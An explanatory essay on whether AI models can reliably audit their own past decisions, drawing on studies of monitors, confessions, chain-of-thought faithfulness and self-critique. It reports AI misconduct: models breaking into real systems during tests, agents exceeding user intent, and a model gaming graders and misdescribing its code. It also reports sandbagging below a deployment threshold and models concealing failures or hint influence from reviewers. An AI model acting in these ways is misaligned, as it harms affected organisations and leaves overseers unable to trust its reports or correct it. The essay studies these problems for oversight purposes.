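# Can an AI system be trusted to audit its own past decisions?

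## What a self-audit is and how to measure whether it works

In a self-audit, an AI model reviews its own past outputs or actions. For example, a coding assistant might reread a program it wrote an hour ago to look for bugs, or a chatbot might search last month's conversations for harmful advice it gave. The practice has spread because AI systems now produce more work than people have time to check.

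By professional standards, a self-audit is an audit only in a loose sense. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets rules for government audits that require auditors to be independent of whatever they audit. The rules list a "self-review threat" to that independence, which is the risk that auditors will not properly evaluate their own earlier judgments or services. This threat arises when an office audits records based on original data it prepared, and it arises every time a model reviews its own decisions. Such reviews may still find real faults, and measurement is needed to tell whether they do.

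### Models, contexts and transcripts

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes answers, essays or computer code by repeating this step, adding each new piece to the input. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and normally leaves unchanged while people use the model. Developers also connect models to tools, so that a model can search the web, edit files or run commands by writing text. A model used this way is called an agent.

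The context is all the text that a model has as input at a given moment, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and the contents of any files it has opened. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information. It remembers nothing from one conversation to the next unless a person or a program copies something across. A model reviewing its own past decision therefore works from a document, unlike a doctor, who remembers making a diagnosis. It is "the same model" only in the sense that it is the same program with the same numbers inside.

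The document is usually a transcript, the saved record of a session's messages and replies, the commands an agent issued and their results. Many transcripts also contain a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. This text is useful but incomplete evidence of why a model did something. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cautioned in a September 2026 assessment of incidents in its own tests that models do not always put all of their reasoning into words.

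Someone can ask a model to review its earlier work in the same conversation, directly after the work, or in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains the work but not the exchange that produced it. The difference matters because models tend to judge an action more kindly when the conversation presents it as their own, according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026).

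### Where models already review their own work

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automated reviewer at OpenAI reads every pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and that this reviewer and the company's code-writing agent are the same underlying model. It also explains that during training, automated checks score the code a model writes, and the scores steer what it learns. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to search old ChatGPT conversations for failures. In one case, which the models flagged as possible misuse, ChatGPT had polished a plea for a gift card that fitted the pattern of a romance scam. Anthropic had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts, selected by a cruder scan from roughly 481 million, to look for incidents in which a model had reached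 the internet from a supposedly closed test.

Some of these reviews are self-audits only in a loose sense, because the reviewer may be a newer or stronger model from the same company. Companies also use models to check an agent's actions just before they happen. These checks make the same kinds of error as reviews of past actions, and the companies have published error rates for them.

### Three jobs under one name

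An audit involves establishing what happened, judging whether it was a failure, and acting on that judgment. A reviewer can do one of these well and another badly.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) illustrates the difference between an audit's factual findings, the judgment of those findings and the response. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models' hacking skills. The prompts said there was no internet access, but there was, and in three incidents a model broke into a real organisation's systems. In July, Anthropic judged this to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the models themselves were disposed to act. By September, it had changed its mind and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, although the basic account of the break-ins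 still stood. Anthropic had halted all such tests before reaching either judgment, on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and one day before it identified the three incidents.

The gap between facts and judgment also shows up in routine checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that screens the commands a coding agent wants to run and blocks the dangerous ones. When engineers reviewed the dangerous commands it had let through, they found that the model had usually detected the danger, such as a deletion or a command that overwrites shared history. A fuller record of the command would not have prevented these errors, because the model had wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user, such as a request to "clean up the PR", as consent to that command.

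Police forces have long separated the jobs on paper. The COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, publishes guidelines for internal affairs units, which investigate complaints against a force's own officers. Each complaint should end in one of four findings. "Sustained" means that, on the balance of the evidence, the allegation is true and the conduct broke the agency's rules. "Unfounded" means that the allegation is untrue. "Not sustained" means that the evidence cannot settle the matter. "Exonerated" means that the officer did what was alleged but broke no rule. Any penalty is decided separately. The balance of the evidence is a low standard of proof; the City of Boston (2026), whose police use the same terms, equates it to a 51% likelihood.

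Two of the findings, unfounded and not sustained, concern what happened, while exonerated concerns whether it was wrong. If a model returns only "pass" or "fail", a pass might mean that nothing happened, that the transcript had too little detail to tell, or that something happened and was acceptable. These distinctions matter because, under the COPS Office guidelines, an unresolved complaint can later count as evidence of a pattern of conduct, but an unfounded one cannot. One agency has an additional category, "Actions Could Have Been Different", for conduct that was less than ideal but not misconduct.

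### Catch rate, false alarm rate, exoneration rate

Three numbers describe how a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of real failures the reviewer flags. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. The false alarm rate is the share of sound decisions the reviewer wrongly flags. The exoneration rate is the share of all reviewed cases that end without a finding of fault, whether or not there was one. For police complaints, it includes every case that ends as not sustained, unfounded or exonerated, so it is much broader than "exonerated" alone.

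The catch rate is the hardest of the three to achieve and to measure. In the *Communications of the ACM* article "Self-Correction in Large Language Models," researcher Ryo Kamoi points out that a model has to detect an error before it can correct it, and that detection is the bottleneck.

Anthropic tested the screening model in its coding agent on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The model missed 17% of them, a catch rate of 83%, and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It works in two stages. The first stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6% of the bad actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, which removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some actions that should have been blocked.

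So a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate beside it. A reviewer that flags everything catches everything. Where to settle between the two depends on what each kind of error costs, and Trębacz and colleagues write the trade down for code review. Let *q* be the chance that a reported bug is real, *S* the damage that a real finding prevents, *V* the cost of the time a person spends checking the report, and *H* the harm that a false alarm does. Reporting the bug is worthwhile when

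$$qS > V + (1-q)H$$

The designers let the reviewer that works alongside engineers miss some mistakes in order to keep false alarms down, because they reasoned that people switch off a noisy tool. For the checks that score a model during training, they accepted more false alarms because they considered missed mistakes worse there.

### What an all-clear is worth

Suppose an AI system has made 1,000 decisions, of which 50 were failures. Two reviewers check every decision. Both have a false alarm rate of 2%, so each wrongly flags 19 of the 950 sound decisions. Reviewer A catches 60% of the failures and reviewer B catches 10%.

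| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 30 | 5 |
| Failures cleared | 20 | 45 |
| Sound decisions flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Sound decisions cleared | 931 | 931 |
| All cases cleared | 951 | 976 |
| Exoneration rate | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| Failures among cleared cases | 2.1% | 4.6% |

A catches six times as many failures as B, but their exoneration rates differ by only 2.5 percentage points. Because failures are only 5% of the cases, catching more of them can't change the exoneration rate much. With false alarms fixed at 2%, the rate ranges from 98.1% for a reviewer that catches no failures to 93.1% for one that catches them all. A few more false alarms can eliminate even this difference. If B wrongly flagged 44 sound decisions instead of 19, it would clear 951 cases, the same number as A, and 45 of them would be failures.

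What a user of the review needs is the bottom row. Write *p* for the share of all decisions that are failures, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. The chance that a cleared decision is nevertheless a failure is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{cleared}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The numerator covers the failures that the reviewer clears, and the denominator covers everything it clears. For reviewer A, the result is 0.02 divided by 0.951, or 2.1%.

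An all-clear is useful to the extent that it lowers the risk of failure below *p*, the risk before anyone has reviewed the decision, which is 5% here. An all-clear from A cuts that risk by more than half, but one from B lowers it only to 4.6%, which is too small a reduction to be of much use. If the catch rate equals the false alarm rate, as it would for a reviewer that flags cases at random, the formula gives *p* again and the all-clear provides no information.

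The result also depends heavily on how common failures are. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a medical test that catches 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones. When half the population is sick, 89% of its negative results are right, but the same test reaches 99% when only 5% are sick. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states the general rule that a negative result deserves more confidence when the disease is rarer. For AI systems, rare failures can make a poor reviewer look good. If only 5 decisions in 1,000 are failures, B's all-clears are wrong less than half a percent of the time, because the system that made the decisions rarely failed.

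Real clearance rates are just as uninformative on their own. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an agent that approves or denies another agent's riskier actions in place of the user. According to OpenAI, it approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. An excellent reviewer of a well-behaved agent could have that rate, but so could a reviewer that approves nearly everything without checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar rate for humans, with users approving 97% of its coding agent's requests. Anthropic also measured a catch rate by having 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same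 commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. Even so, these factors are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the 97% approval rate alone would not have revealed it.

Figures that look like catch rates often measure something else. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that its coding agent wrote entirely, and that 46% of those comments lead to a code change. The second figure helps indicate how often a flag is worth acting on. Neither figure measures how many bugs the reviewer missed, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

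Measuring a catch rate requires a set of known failures, and the result depends on the set. The two-stage check that caught 83% of real overreaching actions caught about 94% of artificial attempts to smuggle out data. Samples are also often small. The check missed nine of the 52 real actions, or 17%, but its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the count excludes failures that nobody noticed. OpenAI's test set for studying its code reviewer has the same limitation, because it contains only bugs that people had already found. Planting known faults among the cases is one way around this.

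A catch rate can also overstate how much a whole review catches if it covers only the cases that reached the reviewer. Anthropic's first search for internet incidents overlooked a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, so the reviewing model could not have caught it.

### Why use a self-audit at all

Self-audits are appealing despite the obvious conflict of interest, in large part because checking work can take less computation than producing it. Writing correct code can require a long search through possibilities, while one well-chosen test may be enough to show that code is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of the known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. The saving was less secure for AI-written code, the kind a model would review in a self-audit, because performance fell faster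 on it than on human-written code as they cut the reviewer's computation budget.

By October 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, which no staff of human reviewers could keep up with. People also tire. In Anthropic's experiment the testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Speed matters for one-off reviews too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether a draft report on the company's risks left out or misrepresented anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a statement of the model's conflict of interest.

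The most interesting argument for self-audit is that a reviewer new to the decision may not know what the user asked for, which files mattered or what the agent had already tried. The COPS Office makes a similar case for insiders in its police guidelines. It wants whoever decides a complaint to consider the views of the officer's commander, who typically knows the officer's history and working conditions better than the head of the agency does. There is also evidence from code review that context helps. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole code base and run programs than when it read only the changed lines.

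But that reviewer gained access to the code, which is different from access to the author's account of it. When Anthropic gave its screening model the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands, the model did worse on the overreaching actions. The engineers suspect that a longer transcript is harder to read and makes the agent's framing more likely to influence the verdict. They now give the model only the user's messages and the agent's commands.

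## Asking the model what it did and why

The simplest way to review a model's decision is to ask the model about it. For example, investigators asked Claude Mythos 5 follow-up questions after a cybersecurity test went wrong in 2026. The answers are useful only if the model has some access to the causes of its behaviour and reports them truthfully.

### Remembering, rereading and reconstructing

A person explaining a past decision may remember making it, reread notes from the time, or work out a plausible reason from general knowledge of how people behave. The listener often can't tell which of these is happening.

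For a model, rereading means using the text in its context, such as its earlier reply or a saved chain of thought. Reconstructing means writing a reason that usually goes with that kind of action. A model can do this for anyone's actions, because it learned from a vast amount of human writing. The nearest thing to remembering is using the numbers the model computed internally as it processed earlier text. Software stores many of these numbers during a conversation to avoid computing them again. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, point out that a model reporting on its last answer can draw on these stored numbers, including any that reflect considerations it never put into words.

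If the same model reads exactly the same text in a new conversation, it computes the same numbers again, apart from rounding differences, so this is less like a private memory than it sounds. A different model would compute different numbers, and so would the original model if someone had removed the chain of thought from the transcript. Having the numbers available also doesn't mean that a model can describe what they did.

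A model's description of how it reached an answer can differ greatly from the process it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, used for various tasks. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the result must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The schoolbook method also gives 95, so a reviewer who checked only whether the explanation justified the answer would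 not have noticed that the model had used a different method.

People also give inaccurate reasons for their own choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed the swap in only about a quarter of cases, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

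Language models have a similar weakness. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains of thought and asked four openly available models to identify the altered ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the models were usually only a little better. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of a chain, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing. Without a warning that the text might have changed, the models did no better than guessing.

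The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, which suggests that they were rereading rather than remembering. When told that one step was missing or reworded, they located it less than 10% of the time. They found an inserted irrelevant step much more often, between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but any careful reader might notice that. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models, whose developers do not let outsiders insert a chain of thought, and they expect those models to do better. Still, the results are a reason to keep the original transcript where nobody can edit it, because the model may not notice if its record is wrong.

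### Signs of limited self-knowledge

Other experiments have found that models have some access to their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such test. Researchers identify a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as "all caps", and add it while the model is running. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought. Nothing in the conversation reveals the concept, so the model can't find it by rereading. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept, and some other models did so less often.

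In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers tell the model that half of the trials are controls with no injected concept, so a model can't look perceptive by always answering yes. But even a correct detection can include invented details. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense". It may have added that detail because of how the question was asked, not because of its internal state.

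*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, adapts methods from animal research to test models through their behavior rather than their own descriptions. In one of its two games, a model can answer a difficult question or pass it to a simulated teammate, and its goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test. Ackerman used statistical controls to remove the effect of clues such as a question's length and subject, from which any reader could guess that it was hard.

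Many of the 17 models skipped the right questions more often than these clues could explain, but the effect was weak. The correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it never exceeded 0.3 (1 is a perfect match), so earlier success accounted for at most about 9% of the remaining variation in those choices. A more sensitive measure, based on how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with the best model's choices.

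The other game is closer to asking about a past decision. Ackerman told each model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said before. For comparison, Ackerman sometimes said only that the earlier response had been lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but many could have done so by other means, such as answering more randomly. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that Ackerman could not explain in such ways.

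Newer models generally did better in these games, and the newest in the study date from August 2025, so current models may have improved further. A sense of which answers are shaky is useful mainly for choosing what to check, and does not explain what caused an answer. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that it is still unclear whether models have genuine self-knowledge or reproduce patterns they memorised in training.

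### Whether stated reasons include the real ones

A chain of thought ought to be better evidence than a later explanation, because the model writes it before reaching the decision. To test a chain of thought, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question without a hint, then again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention it. The researchers check whether the chain of thought does.

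An earlier study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including one that cited a Stanford professor and one supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. A Claude model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

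The hint most relevant to self-audit was a false statement that the model had chosen a particular answer to the same question in an earlier conversation. This hint changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs (11%), and the models acknowledged its influence in only 35.5% of those cases, the lowest rate for any of the written hints. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because some of the changes were probably chance variation, with no influence to acknowledge. Even so, the result suggests that a model can defer to what it supposedly decided before and leave that out of its stated reasoning.

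The exact rates depend on the test. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. Classifying the same responses differently gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Under both methods, there were still many cases where the chain of thought left out something that had apparently changed the answer.

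The final answer is much less informative than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. The model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young found a similar gap and interprets it as models suppressing what they have recognised. That interpretation may be too strong, because Young's prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to say what had influenced them. A review of final answers alone would miss most of the acknowledgments, so the chain of thought is worth keeping for reviewers.

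### Three reasons for a false report

A model may give a false account because it does not know that it failed or what caused the failure. The arithmetic example fits this description, and many of the unmentioned hints might too. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works as a slight bias that builds up over many steps. If so, the model may not decide to follow the hint at any single moment, and may have nothing obvious to report.

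A model may also have the evidence and misread it. It might overlook a line in the transcript showing that a command failed, or misunderstand an ambiguous instruction and sincerely report that it complied. Using a more capable reviewer, or asking the model to check each instruction separately, could correct the report. Neither would help if the transcript contained no trace of the cause.

Finally, a model may conceal a failure it has recognised. Training that rewards answers for looking successful can encourage this, because the model learns to leave out admissions of failure that would lower its score.

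It can be hard for a reviewer to tell a model's accurate account of its work from a false one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, for cheating on programming tasks. When the automated graders reported cheating, peralice at first thought the graders were faulty, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. peralice then found that the numbers in the code differed from those the model had described, and that the difference changed what the solution did. peralice calls this lying, although a model could also misdescribe its code by mistake. The tests took only a couple of days and peralice considers them tentative, but in this case a convincing explanation nearly led a reviewer to dismiss a correct finding.

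### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make concealment less rewarding. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report on whether its answer had followed its instructions.

The model first answers the user as usual. The developer's software then sends it a message requesting a confession. In the confession, the model lists every instruction and goal that the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones. It judges whether the answer satisfied each one and gives its evidence. It also lists any ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

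During training, a separate model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. The answer has its own score, for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and the confession does not affect it. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

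The obvious objection is that a model that has learned to fool the judge of its answers could also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. OpenAI's reply is that an honest confession is usually easier to produce than a convincing lie. Let *h* be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and *d* the chance that it accepts a false denial. Confessing earns more reward on average when

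$$h > d$$

Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming task in which a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick has the higher expected reward. When the model is asked afterwards what it did, a denial might fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead admit the trick and show how it worked, which is easy to check. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward. The argument works best for deliberate cheating, because the model then has evidence of what it did. It cannot offer such evidence for a mistake it does not know it made.

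OpenAI tested the idea by deliberately using a weak judge for both scores. One task was to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of a different length. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. In the chef example, it acknowledged that the labels did not match the word counts.

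OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chance of the model failing to comply and then not confessing was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all responses, including those in which the model complied, so the share of failures it confessed to depends on how often it failed. If it failed in half of its responses, it confessed to about 91% of its failures. If it failed in only 10%, it confessed to 56%.

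A later analysis compared the model's confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because false admissions were already rare. When the model had behaved badly, training made its confessions more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to express only uncertainty.

The method did worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model learned that the developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, OpenAI's judge more often rated the model's confessions as incomplete. Most of these were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it did so to stay below the threshold. That motive would matter to anyone trying to decide whether the wrong answers were mistakes.

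OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions involved genuine confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model had not noticed an error. Training for candour therefore mainly addresses concealment. It may also reduce misreading, because the model has to check its answer against each instruction, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. In some tests, outsiders were worse at detecting the influence of a hint or bias from the confession than from the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer honestly when asked about specific problems but never mention one nobody anticipated.

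The experiment was small, and OpenAI describes it as a proof of concept. It also leaves open whether a model reports more accurately on its own work than on another model's. If not, the stored internal numbers may add little, and a second model could write the report just as well.

### Claude's assessment after each reply

In June 2026, Anthropic began routinely using a related kind of self-report. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

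This is only partly a self-audit, because it mainly concerns the user's conduct. Claude can report a harmful request without admitting any fault, although the record also shows whether Claude complied. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that the system has recorded cases of Claude, working as an agent, taking actions the user had not authorised.

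The method needs little extra computation because Claude can reuse the stored numbers from the conversation instead of processing it all again. 凤凰网 puts it at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate safety models. The user does not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the later conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger model, so they would equal catch rates only if that model were always right. Any harm that both models overlooked is not counted as a miss.

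A 1% false alarm rate can also produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger model's judgments are correct. The assessments would flag 78 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be right. This helps explain why Anthropic asks for a priority score and, according to 凤凰网, groups the flags by organisation every night to find accounts with many serious ones. In one investigation, Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single customer.

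More capable models are much better at this kind of report. In a test of four model sizes, all with a false alarm rate of 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. Anthropic trained Claude to write the assessments first by having it imitate examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then by rewarding it for judging and classifying conversations correctly. When the researchers left cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training examples, Claude still caught most such cases. This training mainly addresses misreading, since it teaches the model to recognise harm in a conversation it can already see. But Claude can inherit the stronger model's blind spots.

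Concealment is a harder problem. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, notes that a prompt that has persuaded a model to help with something harmful may also distort its assessment of the exchange. A separate safety model might understand the conversation less well, but the prompt would not already have persuaded it. A model that assesses its work in the same context may also judge it too leniently, as models do with their own actions. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic used the assessments to block attacks as they happened, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had triggered a block and try again. Hiding the assessments from users removes that feedback but does not stop a deceptive model from lying in its report.

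## Asking the model to find the errors in its own work

In self-critique, the model searches its own output for faults and usually then rewrites it, whereas a confession or self-assessment reports on an answer without changing it. Most experiments use maths, logic or coding problems because the researchers know the right answers and can count how often the model improves on its first attempt.

### How the loop works and where it fails

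The model writes an answer, then writes a critique of it when prompted to look for mistakes. With the critique in its context, it writes a revised answer. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the model finds nothing wrong. If the model gets no new information along the way, researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction.

A model's critique of its own work can miss a real error, so the wrong answer stands and has now passed review. It can also find an error that isn't there, and the revision may then make a right answer wrong. Even an accurate critique may lead only to a different wrong answer. Deciding when to stop is also a problem, because a model that has overlooked an error has no reason to continue. More rounds won't necessarily help. Liangming Pan, who studies self-correction, told Communications of the ACM that models' bias towards their own output grows with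 each round.

A loop can fix many errors and still lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The loop repairs 30% of the 200 wrong answers, a gain of 60, but spoils 10% of the 800 right ones, a loss of 80. The model ends with 780 right answers. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that the loop repairs and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy rises only when

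$$(1-a)r > ab, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad a < \frac{r}{r+b}$$

At these rates the threshold is 75%, so the same loop would help a model that is right 60% of the time and harm one that is right 80% of the time.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case close to the threshold. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Its accuracy fell only from 35% to 34.5%, but it had changed more than a third of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

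The change in a model's accuracy after it revises its work is an imperfect measure of a self-audit, because it depends on both finding errors and fixing them. An auditor who only wants to know which past decisions were wrong needs the critique to be correct, whether or not the revision is.

### Early claims and the 2024 survey

In 2023, several research groups reported that models improved by reflecting on their work. In one method, Self-Refine, a model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its output. In another, Reflexion, an agent wrote notes on what had gone wrong and tried again. The idea was plausible because recognising an error often seems easier than avoiding it. But later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models reviewing their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve, and sometimes did worse.

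Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, traced much of the conflict to the design of the experiments. One Reflexion experiment told the model whether its answer matched the correct one, which would be impossible in real use. Another method, RCI, used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Self-Refine used poor prompts for the first attempt, some with faulty examples, and better prompts for the revision, so some of the improvement came from the better prompts.

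Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone, under fair conditions, on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked when models had reliable outside information or had been trained on many examples of feedback, often more than 100,000.

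### The same error under two names

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because nothing prompts it to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Only the speaker label differed. The errors ranged from the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 to mistakes in multi-step maths problems.

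Tsui tested 14 openly available models that do not reason at length before answering. They often corrected the user's error but left the same error in their own reply. If *u* is the share of cases in which a model reaches the right answer despite an error in the user's message, and *m* is the share when the error is in its own reply, Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

$$1 - \frac{m}{u}$$

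The average blind spot was 64.5%. This is the relative drop in the correction rate from the user's errors to the model's own, not the share of their own errors that the models failed to correct. A model that corrected 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, while leaving 72% of its own errors uncorrected. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

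Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue, which cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but lacked a cue to use it.

The blind spot probably comes from the text used to train models to answer questions. Tsui counted words that can signal a change of mind, such as "wait" and "however", in five ordinary collections of training examples. The median example contained none. People usually present finished answers without their false starts, so these examples rarely show a writer retracting something. Two collections of text by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Training a small model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

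"Wait" is easy to add to a self-audit, but these results probably overstate its value. Every test answer contained an error, so a cue that made a model doubt everything would have scored well. An auditor would also need to know how often the cue leads a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Real errors are also harder to catch than inserted ones. Even when Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

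Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's internal numbers, which each step of writing can enlarge or shrink. They represent the combined effect of the steps as a matrix and use its spectral radius, *ρ*, to measure whether the disturbance grows. In their theory, the blind spot occurs exactly when *ρ* is at least 1, and a word such as "Wait" works if its effect on the internal numbers exceeds

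$$\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

This threshold is zero when *ρ* is 1 and negative above that, so any word should work in exactly the models that have a blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is "vacuous" there. Their explanation of the "Wait" result assumes a *ρ* of 0.95, but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value. They also report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four text models without any intervention, but their separate figures for those models average about 36%. Tsui's account, based on training data, has much better support.

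### When a second look helps

Newer experiments give a more favourable picture than the 2024 survey, at least for some tasks. Stav and colleagues asked five models to revise their answers without outside help. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, in which a model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions to these problems are much easier to check than to find. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had gained nothing on the multiple-choice questions, improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones.

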